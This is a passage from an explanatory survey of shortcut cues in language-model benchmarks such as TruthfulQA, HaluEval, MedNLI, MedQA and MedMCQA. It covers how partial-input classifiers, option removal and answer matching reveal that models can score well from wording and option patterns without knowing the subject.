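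The benchmark's makers responded with a new version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025). It pairs each right answer with one wrong answer, so there is no odd one out. They chose the wrong answers by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the right answer in format and length.

They also argued that models had not been exploiting the old format much, because models got similar results on both versions and nearly all scored higher with two options. They reasoned that a model comparing the options should have done better with more of them. The higher scores are weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 22% with the old format. A model could gain from picking the odd one out in the old format and still score higher on the new version.

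### Six surface features

In September 2026, Namjoo and colleagues tested whether the two-option version still contained cues. They used 790 pairs of answers and measured six features of each answer:

- whether it begins with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- the share of hedging words, such as "usually" or "probably"
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

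They put these into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature *x* a weight *w*, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆))

The classifier had no access to the question or to the meaning of the answer. It classified each answer separately, so it could not compare the two answers in a pair. The researchers trained it on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested every pair. It classified 68.9% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and its AUC was 0.715.

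Negation was the strongest cue, and matching the answers' length and format had not removed it. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, "not" in 96 true and 38 false, and "nothing" in 61 true and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues report on their project page that 25% of true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUC to 0.592, while removing the hedging feature lowered it only to 0.707.

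Namjoo and colleagues caution that a denial is often the right reply to a misconception. A model can therefore learn to prefer denials instead of learning to tell what is true.

To test for this, the researchers used a language model to write 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, then checked the answers themselves. The true answers were short, plain statements, and the false ones were longer, hedged statements that began with a negation. The classifier with six features, trained on TruthfulQA, got every pair wrong. The researchers also trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine small language models, which contain information about meaning. Five of these nine classifiers scored below 50% on the reversed pairs, and the one based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7%. On 131 ordinary factual questions, all nine scored between 53% and 68%. Training on TruthfulQA had led several of the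 classifiers to classify answers by their wording.

Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 83% on the same version of TruthfulQA, about 14 points higher than the six features. Some of the difference may come from cues the features miss, but some probably comes from knowledge, since anyone who knows about digestion can reject an answer that says a watermelon will grow in the stomach, even without seeing the question.

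The 6% figure from *BenchMarker*, on the other hand, may be too low. TruthfulQA's answers often repeat the subject of the question, which makes the question easy to guess. If a model guessed it correctly but still chose an answer because the answer starts with "no", the audit would not count that as a shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues have since released a pruned version of TruthfulQA in which the six features barely predict the right answer.

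### The same audit on other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues applied the six features to thirteen other benchmarks. The classifier received answers in some benchmarks and claims, questions or hypotheses in others. The table shows eight of the results, with TruthfulQA for comparison.

| Benchmark | Text the classifier judged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Correct and made-up answers | 94.4% | 0.973 |
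| MedHallu | Correct and made-up medical answers | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | True and false answers | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Hypotheses | 62.2% | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Hypotheses | 55.8% | 0.591 |
| FEVER | Factual claims | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| OpenBookQA | Answer options | 75.0% | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 61.8% | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Ways of doing everyday tasks | 50.2% | 0.509 |

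AUC is a better measure than accuracy here. In OpenBookQA, for example, three of the four options for each question are wrong, so a classifier that calls every option wrong is right 75% of the time. The AUC on OpenBookQA is 0.542, which shows that the features reveal very little about which option is correct.

HaluEval QA tests whether a model can recognise a made-up answer. A language model wrote the made-up answers, which average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the correct ones. Removing the features related to length and word variety lowered a classifier's AUC from 0.973 to 0.544. The flaw also affects HaluBench, a later benchmark that took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items directly from HaluEval QA.

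MedHallu pairs the conclusions of medical research papers with false conclusions written by a model. Word count alone separates the two with an AUC of 0.710, so length is only part of the problem. A high score on either benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can detect false statements, at least if the model has trained on similar data.

A low AUC doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound, because the benchmark may have cues that the six features don't measure. Namjoo and colleagues designed the features with TruthfulQA in mind. SNLI's AUC is only 0.591 because the features don't include giveaway words such as "sleeping" or "outdoors". PIQA's AUC of 0.509 shows only that these six features predict its answers barely better than chance.

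### Free answers matched to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options and using a method they call answer matching. One model receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model receives the question, this answer and the correct one, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. Unlike a model that grades without a reference answer, the second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

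They first tested the method on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark where software can reliably check free-form answers. They measured how well each grading method agreed with the software using Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Grading method | Agreement with the correct grade (π) |
|---|---|
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
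| DeepSeek-V3 judging the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching the free answer to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching the free answer to a reference | 0.98 |

In multiple choice, 85% of the errors came from giving the model credit for problems it could not solve by itself. A very small model graded almost perfectly when given the reference answer.

For questions answered in words, the researchers graded about 800 responses each for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The best models used for matching agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On GPQA Diamond, 2025 models scored more than 20 points lower with free answers than with options, and the best reached about 60% with free answers. The models' ranking also changed. Part of the drop comes from losing cues, but writing an answer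 is harder than recognising one even when the options contain no cues, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of shortcuts alone.

Evaluating 17 models with answer matching cost no more than evaluating them with multiple choice, and with some graders it cost less. Models wrote longer responses when they were given options, often solving the problem first and then checking each option if their result was not among them. Running the grader added little to the cost.

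The larger drawback is the loss of questions, because many make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is correct?") or have several acceptable answers. Filtering these out removed more than half of the material overall. An automatic filter kept about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions, and human graders then accepted 493 of a sample of 800. The graders kept 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The losses were uneven, with far fewer questions left in law, history and psychology, so the filtered benchmark tests a different mix of subjects. Rewriting questions or listing several correct answers could save some of them, but takes expert time.

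Answer matching also doesn't suit tasks such as translation, summarising or programming, where good answers can differ too much to compare with one reference. It may also create a new shortcut, because the grader could accept a vague answer or one that lists several possibilities. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with free answers.

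## Cues in physician-written inference items and medical exam questions

MedNLI, a clinical inference dataset, suggests that expertise does little to keep clues to the label out of the sentences annotators write. The physicians who wrote it knew far more about what follows from a patient's history, but they used medical versions of the same writing strategies as SNLI's crowd workers, who wrote quickly and had no special knowledge of what they were describing.

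Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, followed SNLI's procedure but used clinicians, because privacy rules kept crowd workers from seeing patient records. The premises come from the "Past Medical History" section of notes in MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database. For each premise, a clinician wrote a true, a possibly true and a false sentence about the patient. Two radiologists and two clinicians in residency training covered 4,683 premises in six weeks, producing 14,049 pairs.

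| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| ALT, AST, and lactate were elevated as noted above | patient has abnormal lfts | Entailment |
| Chest x-ray showed mild congestive heart failure | The patient complains of cough | Neutral |
| Aorta is mildly tortuous and calcified. | the aorta is normal | Contradiction |

Solving the first item requires knowing that ALT and AST are liver enzymes and that "lfts" are liver function tests, while the third requires almost no medical knowledge.

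In a pilot, two clinicians labelled each other's pairs and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They differed mostly over whether a sentence was definitely or only possibly true, because one would think of an exception, such as a patient who was lying. Romanov and Shivade lacked the time and money to have a second clinician check the final dataset, so each pair has only its writer's label.

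### Three habits of physician writers

Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained a simple text classifier on MedNLI's hypotheses alone. It labelled 62.6% of the test items correctly, compared with 33.3% for the majority-class baseline. Similar classifiers had scored 67% on SNLI and about 54% on MultiNLI. The MedNLI classifier came close to the SNLI figure with about a fiftieth of the training data.

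The classifier recognised 73% of the contradictions but only 54% of the entailments, and it labelled nearly a third of the entailments neutral. The terms most strongly linked to each label help explain this. Of the top 15 terms for contradiction, eight begin with "normal", such as "normal vision" and "normal creatinine", and three begin with "no". The neutral terms are mostly common conditions and behaviours, including obesity, joint pain and smoking. The entailment terms are vaguer, such as "comorbidities", "high risk" and "possible".

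No single term explains much of the artifact, since even the most frequent, "smoking", occurs in only 0.42% of the neutral training hypotheses, or about 16 sentences. These figures understate how common the word "normal" is, because Herlihy and Rudinger joined multi-word medical terms into single units and counted "normal vision" and "normal creatinine" separately.

Hypothesis length is a strong cue to the label in SNLI, but it does not help predict the label in MedNLI, where the median hypothesis is five words long for every label. The cue is probably missing because a physician can write a neutral hypothesis by naming a second condition, which takes no more words than naming the first.

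To find out how the physicians wrote to fit each label, Herlihy and Rudinger defined three writing habits and used a standard list of medical subject headings to search the whole dataset for pairs that matched them. If the habits were unrelated to the labels, each label would account for about a third of the matching pairs.

| Habit | Example | Most common label | Share of matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
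| Use a broader term | The premise mentions clindamycin and the hypothesis an antibiotic | Entailment | 45.2% |
| Suggest a probable cause | The premise mentions an altered mental state and the hypothesis a drug overdose | Neutral | 57.8% |
| "Everything is fine" | The hypothesis denies the condition or reports a normal finding | Contradiction | 83.8% |

A model that predicted entailment whenever a hypothesis used a broader term would be wrong more than half the time. Herlihy and Rudinger attribute this to overlap in subject matter, since entailed and neutral hypotheses both tend to mention conditions and treatments related to the premise.

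Hypotheses saying that the patient is fine are a much more reliable cue for contradiction, partly because patients in intensive care seldom have unremarkable findings. A model that expects them to be ill is usually right, but the label is supposed to depend on the premise. In one MedNLI item, the premise reports a colonoscopy that found nothing, and the hypothesis "Patient has no pain" is neutral because the examination doesn't establish whether the patient is in pain. A model that treats every reassuring hypothesis as a contradiction would get this item wrong.

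All three habits resemble the examples in the clinicians' instructions. For the premise "Patient has type II diabetes", the true example was "Patient suffers from a chronic condition", which replaces diabetes with a broader term. The possibly true example was "Patient has hypertension", a condition that often accompanies diabetes. In the false example, the patient's insulin levels were normal without medication. As with SNLI, the data can't show whether the examples caused the habits. Herlihy and Rudinger also point out that busy experts have good reason to write correct but trivial inferences.

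The four clinicians wrote an average of about 3,500 hypotheses each, and because the data were split randomly, the training and test sets probably both include work by all four. Some of the cues could therefore be personal habits, like those Geva and colleagues found in OpenBookQA. Such habits are unlikely to be the main cause, because the cues closely match those in SNLI, which had about 2,500 writers.

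Herlihy and Rudinger then used an automatic filter to separate the items that simple classifiers find easy from the rest. On the difficult part of the test set, the hypothesis-only score fell from 63% to 40%, barely above the 37% from always guessing the most common label. Much of this drop results from the filter's design, since it chose the easy items by how well similar classifiers did on them.

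A more serious limitation is that the classifier did worse when it was also given the premise, even though a reader needs the premise to choose the right label. Its score on the full test set fell from 63% to 51%. The classifier received the two sentences run together, so the words of the premise, which is usually much longer, probably obscured the cues in the hypothesis. The experiments are good evidence that MedNLI contains cues, but they can't show that a model capable of comparing the two sentences relies on those cues. Gururangan and colleagues had tested this on SNLI with proper inference models. MedNLI is still in use, and *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical tasks for language models, includes it with the same three labels.

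### Exam questions about an organ that doesn't exist

Exam boards write questions for candidates who will exploit any unintended clue, so these questions might contain fewer such clues than MedNLI's hypotheses. Two of the most widely used medical benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA, come from exams. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, usually with a short patient case, and MedMCQA has shorter factual questions from Indian entrance exams.

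In MedMCQA, the position of the correct answer is a cue that a model can use without reading the question. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that, across 2,816 single-answer questions, the correct answer was in position A 33.7% of the time and in position D only 18.3%. Always answering A would therefore score 33.7% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Cues in the wording are harder to separate from medical knowledge, because a model that picks the right option may simply know the answer.

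Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tried to rule out medical knowledge as a source of correct answers by asking about an invented organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and then wrote four-option questions from its subsections. This gave 488 questions in English, which the models also translated into French.

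Fourteen models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 63.8% without having seen the textbooks. Two physicians who hadn't seen them either each answered 100 of the English questions and got 27% right, about what guessing would give. They reported that much of the test required recalling made-up facts and that they had resorted to guessing.

The researchers also tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, with and without the questions:

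| What DeepSeek-V3 saw | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Options only | 46.5% | 45.5% |

With the options alone, the model beat guessing by about 21 points, and adding the question raised its score by another 24. Griot and colleagues read a sample of its reasoning, which sometimes included made-up facts about the organ and sometimes treated the invented diseases like real autoimmune ones. The reasoning also referred openly to how exams are written, in one case stating that highly specific answers "are often correct when other choices are generic". The model showed no significant preference for longer options.

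The main objection is that language models wrote the questions. GPT-4 wrote inference hypotheses with stronger cues than those in the hypotheses by SNLI's workers, and wording alone is often enough to identify the machine-written false answers in MedHallu. Griot and colleagues took several precautions, such as using two different models to write the questions and balancing the position of the right answer. None of these would stop a model from wording the right option more specifically than the wrong ones. The two physicians rated the questions at nearly 7 out of 7 for quality, but a person can rate a question highly without noticing that the wording of its options reveals the answer.

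Results from real exams suggest that machine writing isn't the whole explanation. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *ReMedQA* that models scored 40–50% on existing medical benchmarks with the options alone, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 on the invented organ, the Glianorex. The two results may have different causes. On a real exam, a model can use medical knowledge to work out what the question probably was. Nobody knows anything about the Glianorex, so that score has to come from the wording, comparing the options or analogies with real medicine.

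Another objection is that the questions may contain enough information to reason from. Anyone with medical training could infer inflammation from the name of one disease, "Glianorexiditis", and sensibly choose an anti-inflammatory treatment. Such inferences could account for some of the 24 points that the question added, but not for the model's success when it saw no question. The physicians could have made the same inferences, and their low scores suggest either that the inferences didn't help much or that the physicians stopped trying, though with only two physicians it is hard to know which.

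Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on questions about the invented organ, and differences on one test accounted for about 60% of the variation on the other. Griot and colleagues suggest that gains on medical benchmarks may partly reflect better pattern recognition. The same correlation would appear if better models were better at reading and reasoning, so it is weak evidence of shortcuts. The experiment shows that a model can score well above chance on exam-style questions without knowing the subject, but not how much of a score on a real exam comes about in the same way.

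### Taking the options away

If models depend on the answer options, their scores should fall when the options are removed. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested this in September 2026 on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the US exam. Twelve models answered each question once with its options and once in their own words. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each free-text answer matched the answer key.

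| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 |
| Mean of all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

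Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options, by ruling some out or recognising the right one. That is fair, but using the options is not always a shortcut, and at least four other factors contribute to the drop.

Lucky guesses account for a small part of it. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score with four options is

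k + (1 − k) / 4.

A score of 82.3% then corresponds to a *k* of 76.4%, so random guessing explains only about 6 of the 31 points.

Free recall is also harder than recognition. If a question asks which drug caused a patient's cough and lists four, a physician can use medical knowledge to rule out three. Without the list, the physician has to think of the right drug among hundreds. Clinicians don't get a list of possible answers with each patient, so the score without options may be closer to what a clinic needs.

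Some questions also can't be answered as intended without their answer options. For example, one MedMCQA question in the test requires picking "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth. Chandak and colleagues had discarded such questions, but Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question from the three sets they used. The average drop was largest on MedMCQA, at about 36 points, followed by 29 on MedQA and 28 on MedBullets.

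Finally, a reasonable free-response answer can fail to match the key. Several next steps may be defensible for a patient with chest pain, and the options narrow the choice to one. The judge seems reliable, since an independent expert, a veterinarian with training in clinical reasoning, agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts. But those verdicts cover only whether an answer matches the key, not whether it would be good medicine.

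Cues in the wording presumably account for some of what remains, but the experiment can't separate their effect from other causes. The two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine, lost the most overall, and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes a model more dependent on the options. But the smaller MedGemma lost only 28 points on MedBullets, about the average, so the finding is tentative.

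### Guessing the hidden question

The same twelve models also had to reconstruct each question from its options alone. A judge accepted a reconstruction if it tested the same thing as the original. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time.

| Model | Questions reconstructed | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
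| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 92.3% | 88.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% |
| Mean of all twelve | 18.0% | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Accuracy here is for the normal format, with the question and options both visible.

Nananukul and Kejriwal introduced this test as a rough measure of memorisation, reasoning that a model could hardly reproduce a specific clinical question it had not seen before. Their own checks suggest that models may instead have inferred the questions. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 accepted reconstructions, and both rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither run found a reconstruction that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. However, the prompt had asked for a minimal question without invented patient details, which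 might have kept signs of memorisation from appearing.

A further check gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest. Telling them which dataset a question came from made practically no difference to how closely their completions matched the original text, and near-verbatim completions were rare. So the models probably worked out the likely question from the options, as Balepur and colleagues had seen on school science questions.

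Accuracy was only 7.4 points lower on average on the questions a model couldn't reconstruct, which suggests that the scores didn't depend mainly on the ability to reconstruct questions or on memory of them. The drop was small partly because the models were shown each question and didn't need to guess it. For every model, the largest group of items, 56% to 71% of the total, was questions it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct. Questions it both reconstructed and answered correctly made up 7% to 25%.

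The remaining gap of 7.4 points may just reflect differences in difficulty, because a question about a well-known disease is easier both to answer and to reconstruct from its options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that had reconstructed it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly.

This is reasonably good evidence that memorised questions are not the main source of the scores, but it is weaker evidence about cues in general. Some cues are in the options alone, such as when one option is more specific than the others or two options mean the same thing. These cues would work equally well on questions that the model can't reconstruct.

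### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Researchers can also test for reliance on the options by removing only the right answer from a question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, reasoning in writing before each answer.

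| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that the medicine is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons through the case should do equally well on each. The drops are large, but the altered question isn't quite the same task. A model can pick the best of four options in the original while unsure about the others, but in the altered version it has to be confident that all three remaining options are wrong, although the exam's writers designed them to be tempting. Models may also have learned from other tests that "none of the above" is seldom the right answer. That would be a shortcut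 too, but it concerns exam habits, and we could infer little from it about whether a model can reason about patients.

The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. This fits the view that the larger drops came partly from models choosing the most familiar-looking option without working through the case. The test had only 68 questions, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain, and DeepSeek-R1's could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* noted that the test left out newer reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might do better.

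Cocchieri and colleagues included somewhat newer models in ReMedQA, which draws on MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. They tested each question in seven versions. Besides the original and a version with free answers, there were five altered multiple-choice versions:

- The options have no letters, so the model must give the text of its answer.
- Roman numerals replace the letters.
- The right option is always in position D.
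- The model must select all the wrong options.
- "None of the provided options" replaces the right option.

A model gets credit for a question only if it is right on all seven. A second score gives credit whenever the model gives the same answer on all seven, even if that answer is wrong.

| Model | MedQA, right on all seven | MedQA, same answer on all seven | MedMCQA, right on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
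| GPT-5 mini | 65.9% | 68.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.4% | 67.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.6% | 50.7% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.0% | 37.9% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.1% | 11.9% | 6.8% |

These scores are well below the usual 90% or so on MedQA, but the scoring is very strict because a model must get all seven versions of a question right. A model that got each version right 94% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all seven right only 65% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on harder questions and versions, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but a score of 65.9% is compatible with high accuracy on most of the versions.

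The "none of the provided options" version reduced consistency the most for every model, including GPT-5 mini, so the weakness that Bedi and colleagues found persisted in the reasoning models of 2025. It was mainly the smaller models that had trouble when asked to select the wrong options, and they may have struggled more with the unusual instruction than with the medicine.

When the models saw only the options, their consistency across the versions dropped sharply. Cocchieri and colleagues take this as proof that the models were using superficial tricks, but it is weaker evidence than that, because a guess based on partial knowledge would also change easily between versions.

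Extra medical training did not clearly improve reliability. Of three small medical models in ReMedQA, one answered all seven versions of a MedQA question correctly more often than its general counterpart (9.1% compared with 6.1%), and the other two did so less often than theirs. One of those two, MedGemma 4B, also had the largest drop when Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options.

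## How shortcuts are tested for and what the tests can show

The authors of a dataset can check it for cues before they release it, using only the items and a small classifier. The procedure below starts from the partial-input baseline, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber describe it in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), and adds the refinements of later audits:

1. Hide the part that the answer is supposed to depend on, such as the premise, the passage or the question.
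2. Divide the items into five groups, or folds. Train a classifier on four of them and score it on the fifth, then rotate until every item has a score from a classifier that never trained on it.
3. Compare the accuracy with the majority-class baseline.
4. List the words or other features that predict the label best.
5. Score ordinary models, which see the whole item, on the items that the classifier got wrong.

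Splitting the test items into folds for cross-validation lets researchers audit a benchmark that has no training set. Brown and colleagues also prefer this method because a classifier trained on separate data can miss patterns peculiar to the released test items. Their five rounds of training and testing on the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench took 36 minutes on one graphics processor. Items from the same source should go into the same fold, because otherwise the classifier can learn something from one item that helps only with the others from that source. Namjoo and colleagues therefore kept the true and false answers to each TruthfulQA question together, and questions about the same patient in a clinical dataset should also share a fold.

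When a dataset is too small to train a classifier on, researchers can use a classifier trained on a larger dataset made in the same way. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* provides evidence for this, since its classifiers trained on SNLI also worked on GPT-4's hypotheses.

A small gain over the majority-class baseline may be due to chance. On 1,000 items with a baseline of 34%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a score of 36% is very weak evidence that the part of the input shown to the model predicts the label, while 45% would be strong evidence.

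Researchers can test which features a classifier depends on by removing them and retraining, but they have to remove overlapping features together. In the audit by Namjoo and colleagues, removing the feature for answers that begin with a negation left accuracy at 68.9%, although true answers begin that way about four times as often as false ones. The classifier could still use the count of negation words, which carries much the same information. Removing that count instead lowered accuracy to 62.5%.

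The last step shows whether a full model can do more than follow the cue. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, call the result residual accuracy. They audited benchmarks in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to name the step that went wrong. On one of these, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the words of the current step each got 82 of 163 logs right, but they were both right on only 36. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 46 of the 81 logs that the classifier got wrong (57%), so it must have used something that the classifier could not.

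### Competency problems

An author compiling the list of cues in step 4 needs a rule for which words count. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict one in *Competency Problems*. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as a word, should predict the label by itself, and they argue that every complex test of language understanding is one. Meaning depends on how words combine, so even "amazing" isn't always praise, since it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. By this standard, any reliable link between one word and one label is an artifact.

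They test whether a link is reliable with a standard statistic for proportions:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label, which is one third in SNLI. The denominator is the standard error, roughly how far p differs from p₀ by chance.

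If a word appears in 100 hypotheses and 80 of them have the same label, the standard error is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 100), or 0.047, so z is (0.8 − 0.333) / 0.047, about 9.9. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and some would pass the test by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their 1% significance level by 28,000, which gives a cut-off of about z = 5, well below the 9.9 in this example.

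The table compares this word with two other invented ones. Gururangan and colleagues used PMI to rank cue words, but the PMI values here leave out their adjustment for rare words.

| Hypotheses with the word | Share with one label | PMI (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.58 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 80% | 1.26 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 0.26 | 14.1 |

The z-statistic and PMI rank the words in opposite orders. The z-statistic ranks common words highly even if they lean only slightly towards one label, and PMI puts these words near the bottom. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for neutral are "for" and "to", perhaps because writers often added a purpose to make a hypothesis neutral.

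A high z means a link is almost certainly real, but it may still be weak. Predicting the label from only the word in the last row would be wrong 60% of the time. To test whether models learn such links anyway, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as the entire input to ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's confidence in the label was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are nothing like real items, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect in ordinary use could be larger or smaller.

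They also modelled how biased writing produces these values. Imagine someone collecting movie reviews from an unbiased pool with two labels, who throws back a share r of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". Of the "amazing" reviews that remain, the share that are positive is

p = 1 / (2 − r).

If the collector discards none, p is 0.5. It rises to 0.67 if the collector discards half, and to 0.91 if the collector discards nine in ten. Real writers don't work like this, and Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as an approximation of the outcome. But a writer who never thinks to put "outdoors" in a false sentence affects the data in the same way as one who writes such sentences and discards them.

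This formula does not include the number of items, so collecting more data in the same way leaves p unchanged. The standard error shrinks, however, so z grows. With 400 hypotheses instead of 100, the word with an 80% share would have a z of 19.8. Far fewer words passed the cut-off in a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI than in the whole dataset. The number of flagged words is therefore a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes.

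The main objection is that some words rightly carry information about the answer. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting real reviews, but they want it balanced across labels in a test of understanding. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this requirement treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" tend to appear in positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail with reviewers who dislike pizza, whereas hardly anyone uses "amazing" as plain criticism.

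Eisenstein also analyzed a small grammar for such reviews. For no word to predict the sentiment, negated and plain sentences had to be equally common in positive and in negative reviews, which almost never happens in real text. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features the label depends on from those it doesn't, and argues that the first kind is more common in language tasks.

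This objection is convincing for sentiment, where the words of the review express the answer. It is weaker for inference, where the label describes a relation between two sentences. "A man is sleeping" is true of some photographs and false of others, so if hypotheses with "sleeping" are nearly always contradictions, it is because of the pairs people chose to write. Words with high z-scores are only possible artifacts, and someone who knows the task has to check them. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify a harmful correlation without such knowledge.

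### What a low score leaves open

When a classifier does no better than the majority class, the result rules out only the cues that the classifier had access to and could use. Feng and colleagues showed this with two altered versions of SNLI. In one, they made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model receives each hypothesis with all three labels, so it can do no better than chance, while a model that also receives the premise can read the answer from it.

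A premise-only baseline would expose that trick. In the other version, they therefore put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that the label depended on the pair:

| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

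If all nine pairs are equally common, each code word occurs equally often with each label, so its z-statistic is zero and neither partial-input baseline can use the codes. But a model that sees both sentences can get every item right from the codes alone, without understanding either sentence. The word-overlap rule that HANS exposed is a naturally occurring example of the same problem.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only version of BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% with the full premise and hypothesis. The gain equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only version got wrong.

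In one of these items, the premise describes a boy hanging on a pole and "smiling at the camera", and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." Given only the hypothesis, the model predicted entailment. When "camera" was added, it correctly predicted contradiction, and the training items it treated as most similar were mainly about children smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun seems useless to a person. That is debatable for "camera", since people tend to smile for photographs, but the model's input did not include what the boy was doing.

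Whether a test finds a shortcut also depends on the classifier. Xu and Gao also audited logs from a text-game agent called ALFAgent, in which the benchmark's makers had planted one error per run. A rule that chose the last or second-last step was right in only 2 of 311 logs, so someone who tested only this rule could have concluded that the logs had no cues. A simple classifier that read the words of each step in isolation found the error in all 311.

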